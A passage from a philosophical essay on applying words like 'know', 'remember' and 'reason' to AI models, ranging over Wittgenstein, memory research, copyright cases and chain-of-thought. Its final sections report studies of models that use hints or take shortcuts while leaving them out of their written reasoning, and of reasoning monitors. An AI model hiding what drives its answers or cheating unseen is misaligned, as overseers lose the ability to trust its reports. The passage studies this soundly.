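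Even so, a word can apply literally without implying everything it usually implies. A child literally knows the alphabet, but it makes no sense to say that she believes the alphabet. Knowing implies believing only when "know" is used for facts. If the evidence that ChatGPT knows French history is that it gives the right answers, we have to ask whether this is more like the child's ability or a historian's knowledge before we attribute beliefs to it, along with everything that usually comes with them.

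Almotahari stops the argument earlier by suggesting that a language model might be like a reliable clock, which is an indicator and not an informant. We can tell the time from a clock, but it doesn't tell us the time the way a passer-by does. Cappelen and Dever can answer that a clock gives only one sort of information, whereas ChatGPT answers follow-up questions and corrects itself when we point out a mistake. McCarthy's thermostat and the clock fail their condition because neither answers a variety of questions, while a current language model clearly meets it.

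They say that each connection is a reasonable inference, not a definition, and that only strong evidence should overturn it. But our confidence in these inferences comes from dealing with people and some animals. In the experiments by Mancoridis and colleagues, models that could define a rhyme scheme often failed to apply it, although in people, being able to define one is a fairly good sign of being able to apply it. We can't assume that the connections hold for models, so we should test them separately. For belief, we might check whether an agent that says a file is missing then stops trying to open it. It is much less clear how to test whether a program wonders about something when nobody has asked it anything.

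It would be unfair to assume that words have misled everyone who defends literal use. Cappelen and Dever have considered the difference between people and programs at length, and they argue that it matters less than we think. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with them that traditional philosophical views contain assumptions about human beings. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. If they are right, reminding people how the words are ordinarily used won't end the disputes, though it may show them which step they disagree about.

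### Flies that decide

The philosopher Carrie Figdor, in *Pieces of Mind* (2018), defends the literal use of psychological words for a much wider range of things. Biologists write that fruit flies decide and that neurons prefer some stimuli to others, and she thinks they mean this literally and may be right. She relies partly on mathematical models, such as one psychologists use to describe how a person chooses between two options. In this model, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. The same model fits fruit flies choosing between two concentrations of a smell, which take longer to decide when the concentrations are closer together. Figdor concludes that "decide" can refer to the same thing in both cases.

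The practice she defends is common. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) notes that researchers who once looked for cognition in apes and dolphins now also study it in bees, and even in bacteria, plants and slime mould. It asks whether cognition could emerge in computers too.

Figdor's argument is like the chemists' case for calling a tasteless wax an acid. She identifies a model that fits both the old and new cases and lets us predict how long a choice will take. Someone who hears that a fly has decided can correctly use the word to make that prediction. But we also use "decide" to ask for reasons and to hold people to what they have decided. A fly that turned left hasn't gone back on anything if it turns right a moment later. We can accept that the shared model is a discovery and still say that it covers only part of how people use the word.

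Nobody has an equally simple model of "know" that fits both people and programs. Calibration comes fairly close, since we can measure it in both weather forecasters and language models. We can use it to judge how far to trust their probabilities, but not whether either of them could explain why it is going to rain.

### Whether a brain can know anything

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and P. M. S. Hacker made almost the opposite complaint in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They objected to neuroscientists who write that the brain, or part of it, knows, believes or decides things. They argued that only the whole person or animal does this, and called it the "mereological fallacy" to say of a part what makes sense only of the whole. They based the charge on Wittgenstein's remark in §281 that only a living human being, or what is like one, has sensations or is conscious.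 In their view, it makes no sense to say that a brain knows where Burundi is, or that it is ignorant of this.

Dennett replied that he had himself distinguished persons from their parts in the 1960s, but that it needn't be a mistake to say that a part of the brain "knows" something. In his view, parts of the brain do simplified versions of what people do, and scientists can ascribe correspondingly weaker forms of knowledge and belief to them to explain how the whole works. He also complained that Hacker announced rules for using these words without showing that speakers follow them.

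Searle disagreed with Bennett and Hacker for a different reason. He thought they had confused our grounds for saying that someone is in pain with the pain itself. We may rely on behaviour to tell what other people feel and think, but he held that feeling and thinking go on in the brain, much as digestion goes on in the stomach.

Wittgenstein would probably have had some sympathy with Dennett. He allowed people to extend "toothache" to painless decay, so he could hardly forbid neuroscientists to extend "know" to a group of nerve cells, provided they say what they mean by it. Bennett and Hacker's best answer is that some neuroscientists draw conclusions that follow only from the word's old meaning. That is the right kind of objection, but it has to be proved against particular authors, and it doesn't show that the extended use is always wrong.

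Searle's reply is harder to reconcile with Wittgenstein, who agreed that pain isn't the same as pain-behaviour but didn't infer that pain must be a process somewhere else. The reply also seems less natural for knowing than for pain. Asking what process goes on in a sleeping chess player while she knows how to play raises the difficulty behind Wittgenstein's joke about how long such knowing takes.

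Bennett and Hacker wrote about brains, but Shanahan makes a similar distinction about AI when he says that the bare model can't know where Burundi is, while the whole system might be a candidate for knowing it. But it is harder to distinguish the parts of an AI system from the whole than a brain from a person. Designers can connect the same model to a search engine or to a robot, so when people say that "it" knows something, the word's referent is as unclear as when they say that "it" is thinking.

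People don't always follow the rule that only a whole living creature knows things. A man who can't tell us the code for his front door, but can type it, may say that his fingers know it. People also say that the bank knows their new address, though a bank is not alive and has no brain. We find out whether it does by seeing where it sends the next letter. If the letter goes to the old address, a customer may complain that the bank knew perfectly well she had moved, and someone there may have to apologise. She doesn't think the bank has a mental picture of her new house.

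## Remember, and the picture of a store

If a woman learns a friend's address in March and gives it correctly in June, she remembers it. We find out whether she remembers by asking her, as we do with knowing. But remembering connects two times, so people wonder where the address was in April and May. They tend to answer that she had it stored.

### Beads and gramophone records

In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein notes that when we sing a tune we know by heart, each note seems to pull out the next, like pearls on a thread. He then imagines a string of beads coming out of a box through a hole in the lid. We would say that the beads must all have been together in the box before. He points out that this is a hypothesis, because we would have seen the same thing if the beads had come into existence one by one in the hole.

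The hypothesis is an excellent one for real beads, because we know that beads don't appear from nothing, and we can open the box. We have much less evidence for it with tunes. Suppose someone interrupts a man whistling a tune he knows well and asks whether he knew how to go on. He says yes, and it can then seem that the whole rest of the tune must have been present in him at that moment. Wittgenstein asks how long it takes to know how to go on. He suspects that we are confusing the existence of a tune with the existence of a gramophone record of it, and assuming that anyone who produces a tune must be playing it from some sort of record.

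Our ordinary ways of talking encourage us to think of memory as a store. Someone says that Napoleon was crowned in 1804, and when we ask whether he meant the man who won the battle of Austerlitz, he says "Yes, I meant him". The past tense makes it sound as if Austerlitz had been in his mind when he first spoke, though he may not have thought of it until we asked. Wittgenstein says that such forms of expression contain a picture of the mind as a place where we keep what we remember until we express it.

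The picture also explains less than it seems to. If the man whistles from an inner record, he has to pick the right one, which apparently requires remembering how the tune goes. One can reply that a jukebox doesn't have to recognise anything to play the right record when somebody presses a button. That reply works if the record is part of a mechanism in the brain, but not if the man himself is supposed to be looking through his records.

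The picture is much older than the gramophone. In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke called memory the "storehouse of our ideas". In the second edition (1694) he kept this image but added that ideas in the memory are "actually nowhere", and that storing them means only that the mind can often revive them. This is the kind of retranslation Wittgenstein recommends.

### Why must a trace have been left behind?

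In §§305–306 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that the picture of an inner process doesn't show us how we use the word "remember". This point holds whatever the brain is like. A few years later he went further, in a remark that Raleigh discusses. He sees a man he met years ago, recognises him and remembers his name. He asks why this must have a cause in his nervous system: "Why must a trace have been left behind?" He compares the case to plants whose seeds always grow into the same kind of plant they came from, although nothing in the seed corresponds to the plant. To tell what would grow from such a seed, one would have to know its history, because examining the seed wouldn't be enough. He thinks a law of nature might likewise connect an earlier state of a system with a later one without covering anything in between. If this upsets our concept of causality, he thinks the concept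 is overdue for upsetting.

Majetschak quotes Wittgenstein's explanation of why people resist the idea that no process in the brain matches our thoughts. They think accepting it would force them to admit a ghostly soul alongside the body. Wittgenstein thought they could reject both the matching process and the soul. In 1948 or 1949 he wrote that nothing seemed more possible to him than that people would one day decide that no copy in the nervous system corresponds to a particular memory.

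Raleigh considers several milder readings of these remarks. For instance, a memory might depend on connections spread throughout the brain, with no single location. But physiologists could still investigate those connections, whereas Wittgenstein suggested that some psychological phenomena can't be investigated physiologically at all. Raleigh concludes that Wittgenstein meant what he wrote, and that his claim is not credible in light of modern neuroscience.

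Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic Stimulation of a Hippocampal Engram Activates Fear Memory Recall*, studied cells in the mouse hippocampus, a part of the brain that animals need for remembering places. They altered the mice so that any of these cells that became active would make a light-sensitive protein. A drug in the food prevented this, so the researchers could choose when to label cells. They took the mice off the drug, put them in a chamber and shocked their feet. Then they restored the drug, moved the mice to a different chamber where nothing bad had happened to them, and shone light on the labelled cells through an optical fibre. The mice froze, as frightened mice do, and froze much less when the light was off.

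The researchers also tested whether light alone could have caused the freezing. Mice that had gone through the same procedure without shocks didn't freeze, and neither did mice whose cells lacked the protein. In other mice, the researchers labelled the cells that were active in a harmless chamber, then shocked the mice somewhere else while the drug prevented any new labelling. Shining light on the labelled cells didn't make these mice freeze, so it mattered that the cells had been active during the frightening episode.

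This is strong evidence against the idea that the nervous system might contain nothing corresponding to such a memory. Something in the mice's brains lasted from the shocks to the test, and the researchers could act on it. After many experiments of this kind, it would be surprising if people's memories left no trace, even though this result concerns fear in mice and not a man's remembering a name. The seed example is also weaker now, because biologists can tell a great deal about a plant from the DNA in its seed.

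Wittgenstein's remark about a *copy* is harder to refute. Nobody could have worked out from the labelled cells what the chamber looked like. The researchers knew which episode the cells belonged to because they had chosen when to label them, so they relied on the cells' history, as with the seeds. Later methods may let scientists read more from the cells themselves.

The research on mice doesn't affect his argument in §§305–306. The researchers took freezing as their sign that a mouse remembered, because that is how mice behave when they return to a place where something hurt them. If light had made a mouse freeze although nobody had ever shocked it, we wouldn't say that it remembered being shocked, whatever its cells were doing. The freezing also doesn't show whether the mice recalled the first chamber or merely felt afraid.

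### Retaining and storing

Norman Malcolm, the friend who had written to Wittgenstein about Turing's paper, criticised theories of memory traces at length in *Memory and Mind* (1977). He thought philosophers and psychologists had too easily assumed that whatever is retained must be stored. If the woman still remembers the address in June, she has retained it, but this means only that she learnt it and hasn't forgotten it. A boxer can retain his title for three years without storing it anywhere. Bennett and Hacker later objected on similar grounds to talk of memories stored in the brain.

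C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher defended memory traces in *Remembering* (1966). They describe a painter who sets out to paint an imaginary farmyard. His parents recognise it, down to the details, as a place he saw once as a small child. He believes that he made it up, but Martin and Deutscher think we should say that he was remembering. He would not have been remembering if the picture matched the farm only by coincidence. The difference seems to be whether seeing the farm helped to produce the picture, and they argue that it could do so only through something that lasted in him from childhood.

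The example shows that remembering requires some connection with the past, which Malcolm's account of the woman's address makes easy to overlook. People who believed they thought with their hearts could have made the same judgment about the painter, so the example doesn't show that the word "remember" implies a trace in the brain. Scientists found out that the connection runs through brain cells, and Malcolm was wrong if he thought criticising the word could make this less likely.

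### How machines came to have a memory

In June 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote the *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, a plan for an electronic computer. He reasoned that any device that carries out long calculations must have "a considerable memory", since it has to keep its instructions and intermediate results until it needs them. He called the parts of the machine "organs", and compared the memory and the units for arithmetic and control to the neurons that connect our senses with our muscles. So he deliberately took the word "memory" from human beings.

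The device he had in mind for much of this work was a tube of mercury. A circuit turned electrical pulses into sound waves, which travelled along the tube to another circuit that turned them back into pulses and sent them round again. We can easily retranslate "The number is in the machine's memory" as "The machine is keeping the number and can use it later". Even here the picture of a box of beads doesn't quite fit, because the number never stayed in one place and lasted only as long as the machine kept repeating it.

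British engineers often preferred the word "store", which Charles Babbage had used in the 1830s for the part of his planned Analytical Engine that would hold numbers. Turing also used it in his 1950 paper, where he wrote that the store corresponds to the human computer's paper, including the paper on which his book of rules is printed, and that part of it corresponds to his memory only to the extent that he does sums in his head. "Store" is the plainer word, and someone who uses it is less likely to wonder whether the machine remembers an earlier calculation as a person would.

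Psychologists then took the machine as a model for people. In *Human Memory* (1968), Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin described information passing from a sensory register to a short-term store and then to a long-term store. They compared the fixed parts of this system to a computer's hardware and built-in programs. They compared the methods a person chooses, such as repeating a telephone number to herself, to programs that a user writes. Psychologists were now borrowing "store" and "retrieval" from engineers, who had earlier borrowed "memory" from descriptions of people. Some of the similarity between the two descriptions came from this borrowing, but someone who noticed it later might take it for a discovery.

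Still, the theory was more than a picture, because it could be wrong. If information has to pass through the short-term store, someone with a badly damaged short-term store should have trouble learning anything new. In 1970 Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described a man who could repeat only about two digits but whose long-term learning was normal. This led psychologists to change the theory. Wittgenstein complained that in psychology problem and method pass one another by, but here an experiment answered a question raised by the comparison with computers.

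### Parameters, conversations and saved notes

People now use "memory" for at least three things in AI systems, and a user who confuses them may be wrong about what the system will do.

When people say that a model remembers something, they sometimes mean that it can produce it because of its training. "The model remembers that Burundi is south of Rwanda" then means "Training adjusted the model's parameters so that it usually gives this answer". We also say that people remember events, but this use applies less well to models. Someone who watched the first moon landing may remember it, while her granddaughter remembers only that it happened. A model trained on a thousand eyewitness accounts is like the granddaughter in this respect.

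Researchers have given "memorise" an exact sense for language models. Carlini and colleagues, in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), count a passage of the training text as memorised if the model reproduces it exactly when given the words that precede it. They found that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise passages repeated many times in the training text. One model with six billion parameters had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training text. Their definition is based on what the model produces, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether the passage is *in* the model.

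In other cases people mean the text of the current conversation. When a user says that a chatbot remembers what she told it ten minutes ago, we can say instead that the text the model is using includes her earlier message. Each time she writes something, the system gives the model the conversation so far, or as much as will fit. The model is like the clerk in Turing's 1936 paper who does one step at a sitting and relies on a note he left himself. If the conversation gets too long and the system drops its beginning, the user may say that the chatbot has forgotten it. But while a hint may help a person recall something he has forgotten, it won't bring back a message that the model no longer receives.

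Many chatbots also save notes between conversations. "It remembers that I'm a vegetarian" then means that the system has saved a sentence saying so and adds it to the text of later conversations. A woman who reads in an old diary that she had lunch with a Mr Jones, but can't recall it, will say that she must have had lunch with him, not that she remembers it. By this standard the chatbot doesn't remember the earlier conversation. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers would probably apply a looser standard. *The Extended Mind* (1998) describes Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything down in a notebook that he always carries. They argue that the notebook plays the same part in his life as memory does in other people's, and that he believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks it up. That is plausible for an address but less so for the lunch, since Otto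 could read about a lunch in his notebook and still not remember it.

The differences matter when someone wants a system to forget. Suppose a user tells a chatbot her address and later deletes the saved note that contains it. The address may still be in the text of the current conversation. If she starts a new conversation instead, the note may still be there. If the company has already trained a model on what she wrote, neither step changes the model's parameters. If she thinks of the system's memory as one store, like a drawer, she will believe that deleting the note removed the address.

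### Nine songs in Munich

Whether a model's parameters contain what it has memorised has also become a legal question. GEMA, which manages the rights of composers and lyricists in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics to train its models. A user who simply asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of one of the songs could get large parts of them almost word for word.

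GEMA said the lyrics were stored in the parameters. OpenAI answered that its models don't store particular texts but reflect statistical patterns in all the training data. BananaIP's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability* explains that OpenAI also argued that the model itself produces only probabilities. A further, partly random procedure then picks the words.

On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court in Munich decided largely in GEMA's favour. It treated the lyrics as fixed in the model even if they were there only as probability values, and Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* reports that the court counted this as "reproduction in any form". GEMA didn't have to show which parameters held which song. The court compared ChatGPT's output with the originals and concluded that the passages were too long and complex to match by coincidence. ChatGPT made up some words,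 mostly at the beginning or end, but the songs were still recognisable.

The court inferred what was inside the model from its output, as we do with the beads. That inference isn't always safe. A pocket calculator shows 500 when someone enters 25 × 20, but nobody had to store that answer in it, because it works out products by a general method. No general method can work out the words of "Über den Wolken" from the title. The user hadn't supplied them, and random choices would hardly ever produce a whole verse. So whatever produced these words must have been in the parameters, and it was there because of training on the lyrics. This inference is much better than the one about the whistler, since engineers know everything that goes into the calculation.

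OpenAI could accept all this and still deny that the parameters contain a copy. We can describe the facts without the words "memory", "store" or "copy". Training on the lyrics set the parameters so that the model will produce most of a song when someone asks for it by name. The parties disagreed about whether the law should treat this as a reproduction. The answer mattered because European law allows people to copy works for text and data mining, the automatic analysis of large amounts of material, and OpenAI relied on this exception. The court held that the exception covers temporary analysis but not lasting reproductions in a model.

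OpenAI appealed. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports the company's objection that the judgment misunderstands how the models work, because they store no copies of their training data that someone could simply retrieve. This is right if "retrieve" means opening a file, but asking for a song by its title and getting most of the words is also a simple way to retrieve them.

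The same court ruled for GEMA again in July 2026, this time against Suno, an American company whose program generates music. The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* says the case concerned six well-known songs, and Tageblatt's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026) presents the central question as whether the AI stores them. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to an MP3 file, which compresses a recording and loses some of its detail.

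An MP3 file is a long list of numbers that a program must decode before anyone can hear the song, but we still say the song is on the computer. So OpenAI and Suno can't show that their models contain no songs just by saying that the models contain only numbers. But an MP3 file holds one recording, which its owner can delete without affecting any other. In a model, the same parameters help produce many songs, including new ones, so nobody can remove one song by deleting a particular section of the numbers.

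### Photographs in London

A week before the first Munich judgment, a court in London reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its complaint that its pictures were copied for training, because it had no evidence that the copying happened in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its complaint about the images the model produced. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Stability had agreed to block the prompts in question.

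The remaining copyright claim was about importing. British law forbids people to import an "article" that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy" of a work. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court had to decide whether the model was an infringing copy. Getty argued that it was, because making it had involved copying Getty's photographs, and this copying would have been unlawful in Britain. Getty didn't claim that the model stored any of the photographs.

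The judge accepted that an article could be something intangible, such as a file in cloud storage. But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, at least for a moment. In an earlier case about computer games, a court had ruled that a memory chip was an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held data from a game. She found that Stable Diffusion had never contained a copy of Getty's photographs. Its parameters were the product of patterns and features they had "learnt" during training.

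Both sides' experts agreed that the model doesn't store its training data. One of them said that a dataset used in training took up about 220 terabytes, while the parameters fit into a file of 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 64,000 times smaller. That file is too small to hold all the pictures, but it could hold some, since it has room for a thousand photographs of three megabytes each. The experts also agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to ones it was trained on, usually when the same picture occurred many times in the data. They called these images "memorised", but there was no evidence that the model had memorised any of Getty's.

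The Freelance writes that the Suno judgment directly contradicts this one. It may do so in spirit, but the courts had different facts before them. In Munich the judges compared the models' output with the original songs. In London Getty dropped its claim that some of the model's images copied its photographs before the judgment, so Smith didn't have to rule on it. If Getty had shown that one of its pictures came out almost unchanged, and had argued that the model therefore stored it, she would have had to decide whether the model contained a copy, and her test gives no way to tell.

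The technical facts did much to decide both cases, but each case also depended on a decision about a word. The London court had to decide whether "copy" covers something made by copying, and the Munich court whether "reproduction" covers a set of numbers from which a program can produce a song. Smith refused to rely on the lawyers' analogies, which came mostly from Stability's side, because they were always controversial and she found them no real help. But she could hardly avoid the analogies built into words such as "learnt" and "memorised".

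Each side in these disputes is helped by a different comparison. A singer who knows "Über den Wolken" by heart can produce the words when someone asks for the song by name, and nobody thinks she brings a copy of it into the country when she crosses the border. It seems harsh to call a model a copy if it learns as she does, but absurd not to if it is more like a gramophone record. One argument for the record comparison is that a company can duplicate and distribute a model. Smith found that people in the United Kingdom might have downloaded versions of Stable Diffusion millions of times. Someone who downloads a model that will produce a song on request no longer needs to buy the song, which gives a court a reason, absent in the singer's case, to call the model a copy.

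Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in a short High Court ruling of 16 December, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). She called the meaning of "infringing copy" a pure question of law on which reasonable lawyers might differ. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* was published in the week Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal. The judges can decide the appeal without saying when a model that has memorised a picture contains it, because everyone agrees that the model in this case stores none of Getty's photographs.

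## Reason, and how AI researchers name what programs do

The judges in Munich and London got words such as "learnt" and "memorised" from computer scientists, who often name programs after human abilities. Some computer scientists have complained about this practice. The best-known complaint is *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) by Drew McDermott, an American AI researcher who thought that sloppy habits were damaging his field's credibility. He admitted to having these habits too, as Ireson-Paine points out in a review with the same title.

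### Wishful mnemonics

Programmers name the parts of a program to remember what each part is for. McDermott calls such a name a "wishful mnemonic" if it describes what the programmer would like the part to do rather than what it does. A researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND is begging the question "until proven innocent", and he is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott advises him to call it G0034 instead and see whether he can convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

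Suppose a hotel has a program that deals with messages from guests. Its main routine is called UNDERSTAND and has three instructions:

- Look in the message for a word that is on the list FOODS.
- If there is one, copy it into GOAL and send GOAL to the kitchen.
- If there isn't, print "Please say that again".

Suppose a guest types "I'd like some soup" and gets soup. The program seems to have understood him. If we rename the routine to G0034, the list to G0035 and GOAL to G0036, the program does exactly what it did before, but we can see more easily that G0034 only looks for a word and passes it on. We then won't be surprised when another guest types "Please, no more soup" and gets soup. With the old names, we might have said that the program misunderstood her and needed to get better at negatives, as if it had already understood the rest of the message.

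McDermott used the same test on programs that were supposed to contain knowledge. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, describes his example of a program that records that happiness is a state of mind by linking the label HAPPINESS to the label STATE-OF-MIND. If we rename the second label G1073, the program records only that happiness is a G1073, which McDermott said "looks much more dubious". If we rename HAPPINESS too, nobody can tell that the record has anything to do with happiness. The program never used the labels' meanings, which its readers supplied.

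McDermott's renaming differs slightly from Wittgenstein's retranslation. When we retranslate "The program understood that the guest wanted soup" as "The program found 'soup' in the message and sent it to the kitchen", we describe what happened. After renaming something "G0034", we still have to read the instructions to find out what it does before we can retranslate. McDermott himself retranslated the name of the General Problem Solver, a program from the late 1950s. He thought the name had caused needless excitement and said the program should have been called the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

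The renaming also can't show that a program *doesn't* understand. If a physiologist labeled every part of a brain with a meaningless code, understanding wouldn't be on her list, though the brain's owner might understand a great deal. McDermott allows for this, since he leaves the researcher free to convince people that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

There is no sign that McDermott took the idea from Wittgenstein. He offers it as advice to programmers, who can easily see for themselves that a program runs the same whatever they call its parts. McDermott, like Hartree with his complaint about "electronic brains", mainly feared that people would overestimate what a program could do. Wittgenstein worried about confusion that can remain even when people know the facts, as it does for his scientist and doubter, who know all about the tooth.

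McDermott's test is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody writes a routine called UNDERSTAND for it and its parameters have no names. People use psychological words both to describe the model and to instruct it, and we can't replace the words as freely in instructions. A model told to "think step by step" may answer better than one told to "G0034 step by step", because people's use of "think" shaped its parameters.

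Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, looks for wishful mnemonics in how researchers talk about their results. David Silver, who led the research on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, said of one game that it was only towards the end that AlphaGo thought it would win. His remark loses little when restated without the word "thought". AlphaGo estimates its chance of winning as it plays, and in this game the estimate became high only towards the end.

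Mitchell's complaint about the names of tests is stronger. Researchers had named two tests the "Reading Comprehension Dataset" and the "General Language Understanding Evaluation". When programs scored higher on such tests than people hired to take them, headlines said computers were getting better than humans at reading. Mitchell replies that the tests covered only a small part of reading, and that programs could often find the right answers through statistical shortcuts. The headlines are evidence that some people did draw the wrong conclusion. Language models have improved greatly since 2021, so the claim might now be true of many kinds of reading, but the scores at the time didn't show that.

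### Names for the text before an answer

Language models often do better on problems with several steps if they produce some text before the answer. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) mentions that Maxwell Nye and colleagues, who tried this early on with computer programs, called the text a "scratchpad". The name suits the text well, because it is similar to the squares Turing's clerk used for rough notes and doesn't suggest that the text itself thinks.

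The name that caught on came from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave models eight sample problems with worked answers. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. In the worked answer, two cans of three make six balls, and five plus six makes eleven. They then gave the model a new problem, and it usually wrote out similar steps. On a set of school mathematics problems, this more than doubled the scores of the largest models.

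Wei and colleagues grant that one could call these steps a solution. They prefer "chain of thought" because the text mimics a person thinking through a problem, and because people usually give a solution after the answer. Near the end of the paper they say that this resemblance leaves open whether the network is actually "reasoning". Yet in their title the method "elicits reasoning", which implies that the model reasons, and perhaps that it could do so all along.

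Researchers already called such problems "reasoning tasks", so the title may mean only that worked examples help models solve problems that people solve by reasoning. This milder claim covers everything the experiments found and is still interesting.

We also use "reasoning" for what is written on a page. A mathematician can say that the reasoning in a proof is sound without knowing who wrote it or how the writer found it. Wei and colleagues examined 50 texts in which one model had reached the right answer, and found the logic and mathematics correct in 48. In this sense, these texts contain reasoning, and so do the proofs that AI systems now produce. Of 50 texts with wrong answers, a little under half were almost right, and the rest had serious errors.

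Wittgenstein described thinking as operating with signs, which the hand does when we write. A pupil who does long division on paper is calculating as he writes, not reporting a calculation he has done elsewhere. This suggests that "reasoning on paper" is a fair description of a model's text if the text plays the same part in producing its answer. Wei and colleagues tested whether it does. In one test a model printed a row of dots in place of the steps, and in another it gave the steps after the answer. Both times it did about as well as it did without steps. So the steps helped only when the model wrote them before the answer.

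Companies later trained models to produce such text without sample problems, and called them "reasoning models". Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1. The model produces many texts, each ending in an answer to a problem. A separate program checks the answers, and training then makes texts that end in right answers more likely. The program doesn't check whether the steps are correct or lead to the answer.

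For this reason Kambhampati and colleagues want researchers to stop calling the text "reasoning" or "thinking", and suggest "derivational trace" instead. They accept that the text improves the answers, but deny that it shows users how the model works. One of their examples is the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported, when R1 printed "aha" partway through a problem as if it had suddenly realised something. They reply that a person's "aha" may indicate a sudden change in her internal state, whereas the model has no such state and the only change is that its text is one word longer.

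The criticism depends on a doubtful picture of people. Wittgenstein's B, who exclaims "Now I can go on!", isn't reporting a change inside him, and we judge his exclamation by whether he does go on. We could judge R1's "aha" the same way, by checking whether R1 solves more problems after printing it than when it is equally stuck and doesn't. One word can also greatly affect what a program writes next if it generates each word from all the earlier ones. But DeepSeek would need results from such a comparison before treating "aha" as a sign of insight, since R1 had learnt from a great deal of text in which people say it.

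*Beyond Semantics* (2025), a paper from the same group, gives their view more support. The researchers trained small models to find paths through mazes, using examples that included the steps a standard search method had taken. For some models, they paired each maze with the steps for a different maze. These models did about as well as the others, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. So text can help a model even if it makes no sense as a way of reaching the answer. The experiment doesn't show that this is true of large models that write in English, and the row of dots suggests that irrelevant text doesn't always help.

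### Reasons and causes

Wei and colleagues also call the text an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour that suggests how the model might have reached its answer. This goes further than saying that the text helps to produce the answer, because a text could do that and still leave out something that influenced the answer more.

In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein says that giving a reason for an action means showing a way that leads to it. This may be the way the person actually went, or only a way they could have gone in accordance with accepted rules. For example, a man who guesses that 17 × 3 is 51 can justify his answer afterwards by adding three seventeens, even though he didn't reach it that way.

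In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested which kind of reason models give. They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model changed its answer to A when it saw the hint, the hint had almost certainly caused the change. The researchers then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and R1 in 39 per cent. In the other cases, the models usually wrote as if they had reached A by working through the question.

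In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and choosing that answer earned a reward. The model learnt to choose the wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six versions of the experiment, its output mentioned the hint in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

People can also fail to mention what influenced them. Kambhampati and colleagues cite the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who in 1977 described shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to take the pair furthest to the right, but when the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned its position. We conclude that the shoppers' explanations aren't always the best guide to what influenced them, not that shoppers never reason. Chen's results support the same conclusion about models.

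A model can also easily use a hint without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that a model's written reasoning is much more revealing when the model can't do the task without it. A man can hide that he copied one answer, but if he has to do a long calculation on paper, anyone who reads it can see what he was calculating. So whether we can rely on written reasoning depends partly on how hard the task is.

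It also depends on training. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which it accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to what a model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked much better than it had. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found something similar in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). When they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it often went on cheating without writing about it.

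We can restate "the model learnt to hide what it was doing" as "the penalty made the model less likely to mention shortcuts, but didn't reduce its use of them as much". If a teacher takes off a mark whenever a pupil writes "I guessed" in the margin, she will soon see fewer such notes, though the pupil may guess just as often. But the pupil would know what he was leaving out and why. We can't tell from Google's figures whether anything in the model corresponds to this, and the engineers have good reason to avoid such penalties either way.

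When a person gives her reason for doing something, we also hold her to it. If she says she turned down an applicant because he had no licence, we expect her to turn down the next applicant without one, or explain why not. In Chen's experiments, the researchers tested the written reasoning as a hypothesis about what caused the answer, rather than treating it as a commitment of this sort. A bank customer who asks why a program refused her a loan may want to know both what caused the refusal and what the bank is prepared to defend. She may not learn either from the program's written reasoning alone.

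### Strategic polysemy

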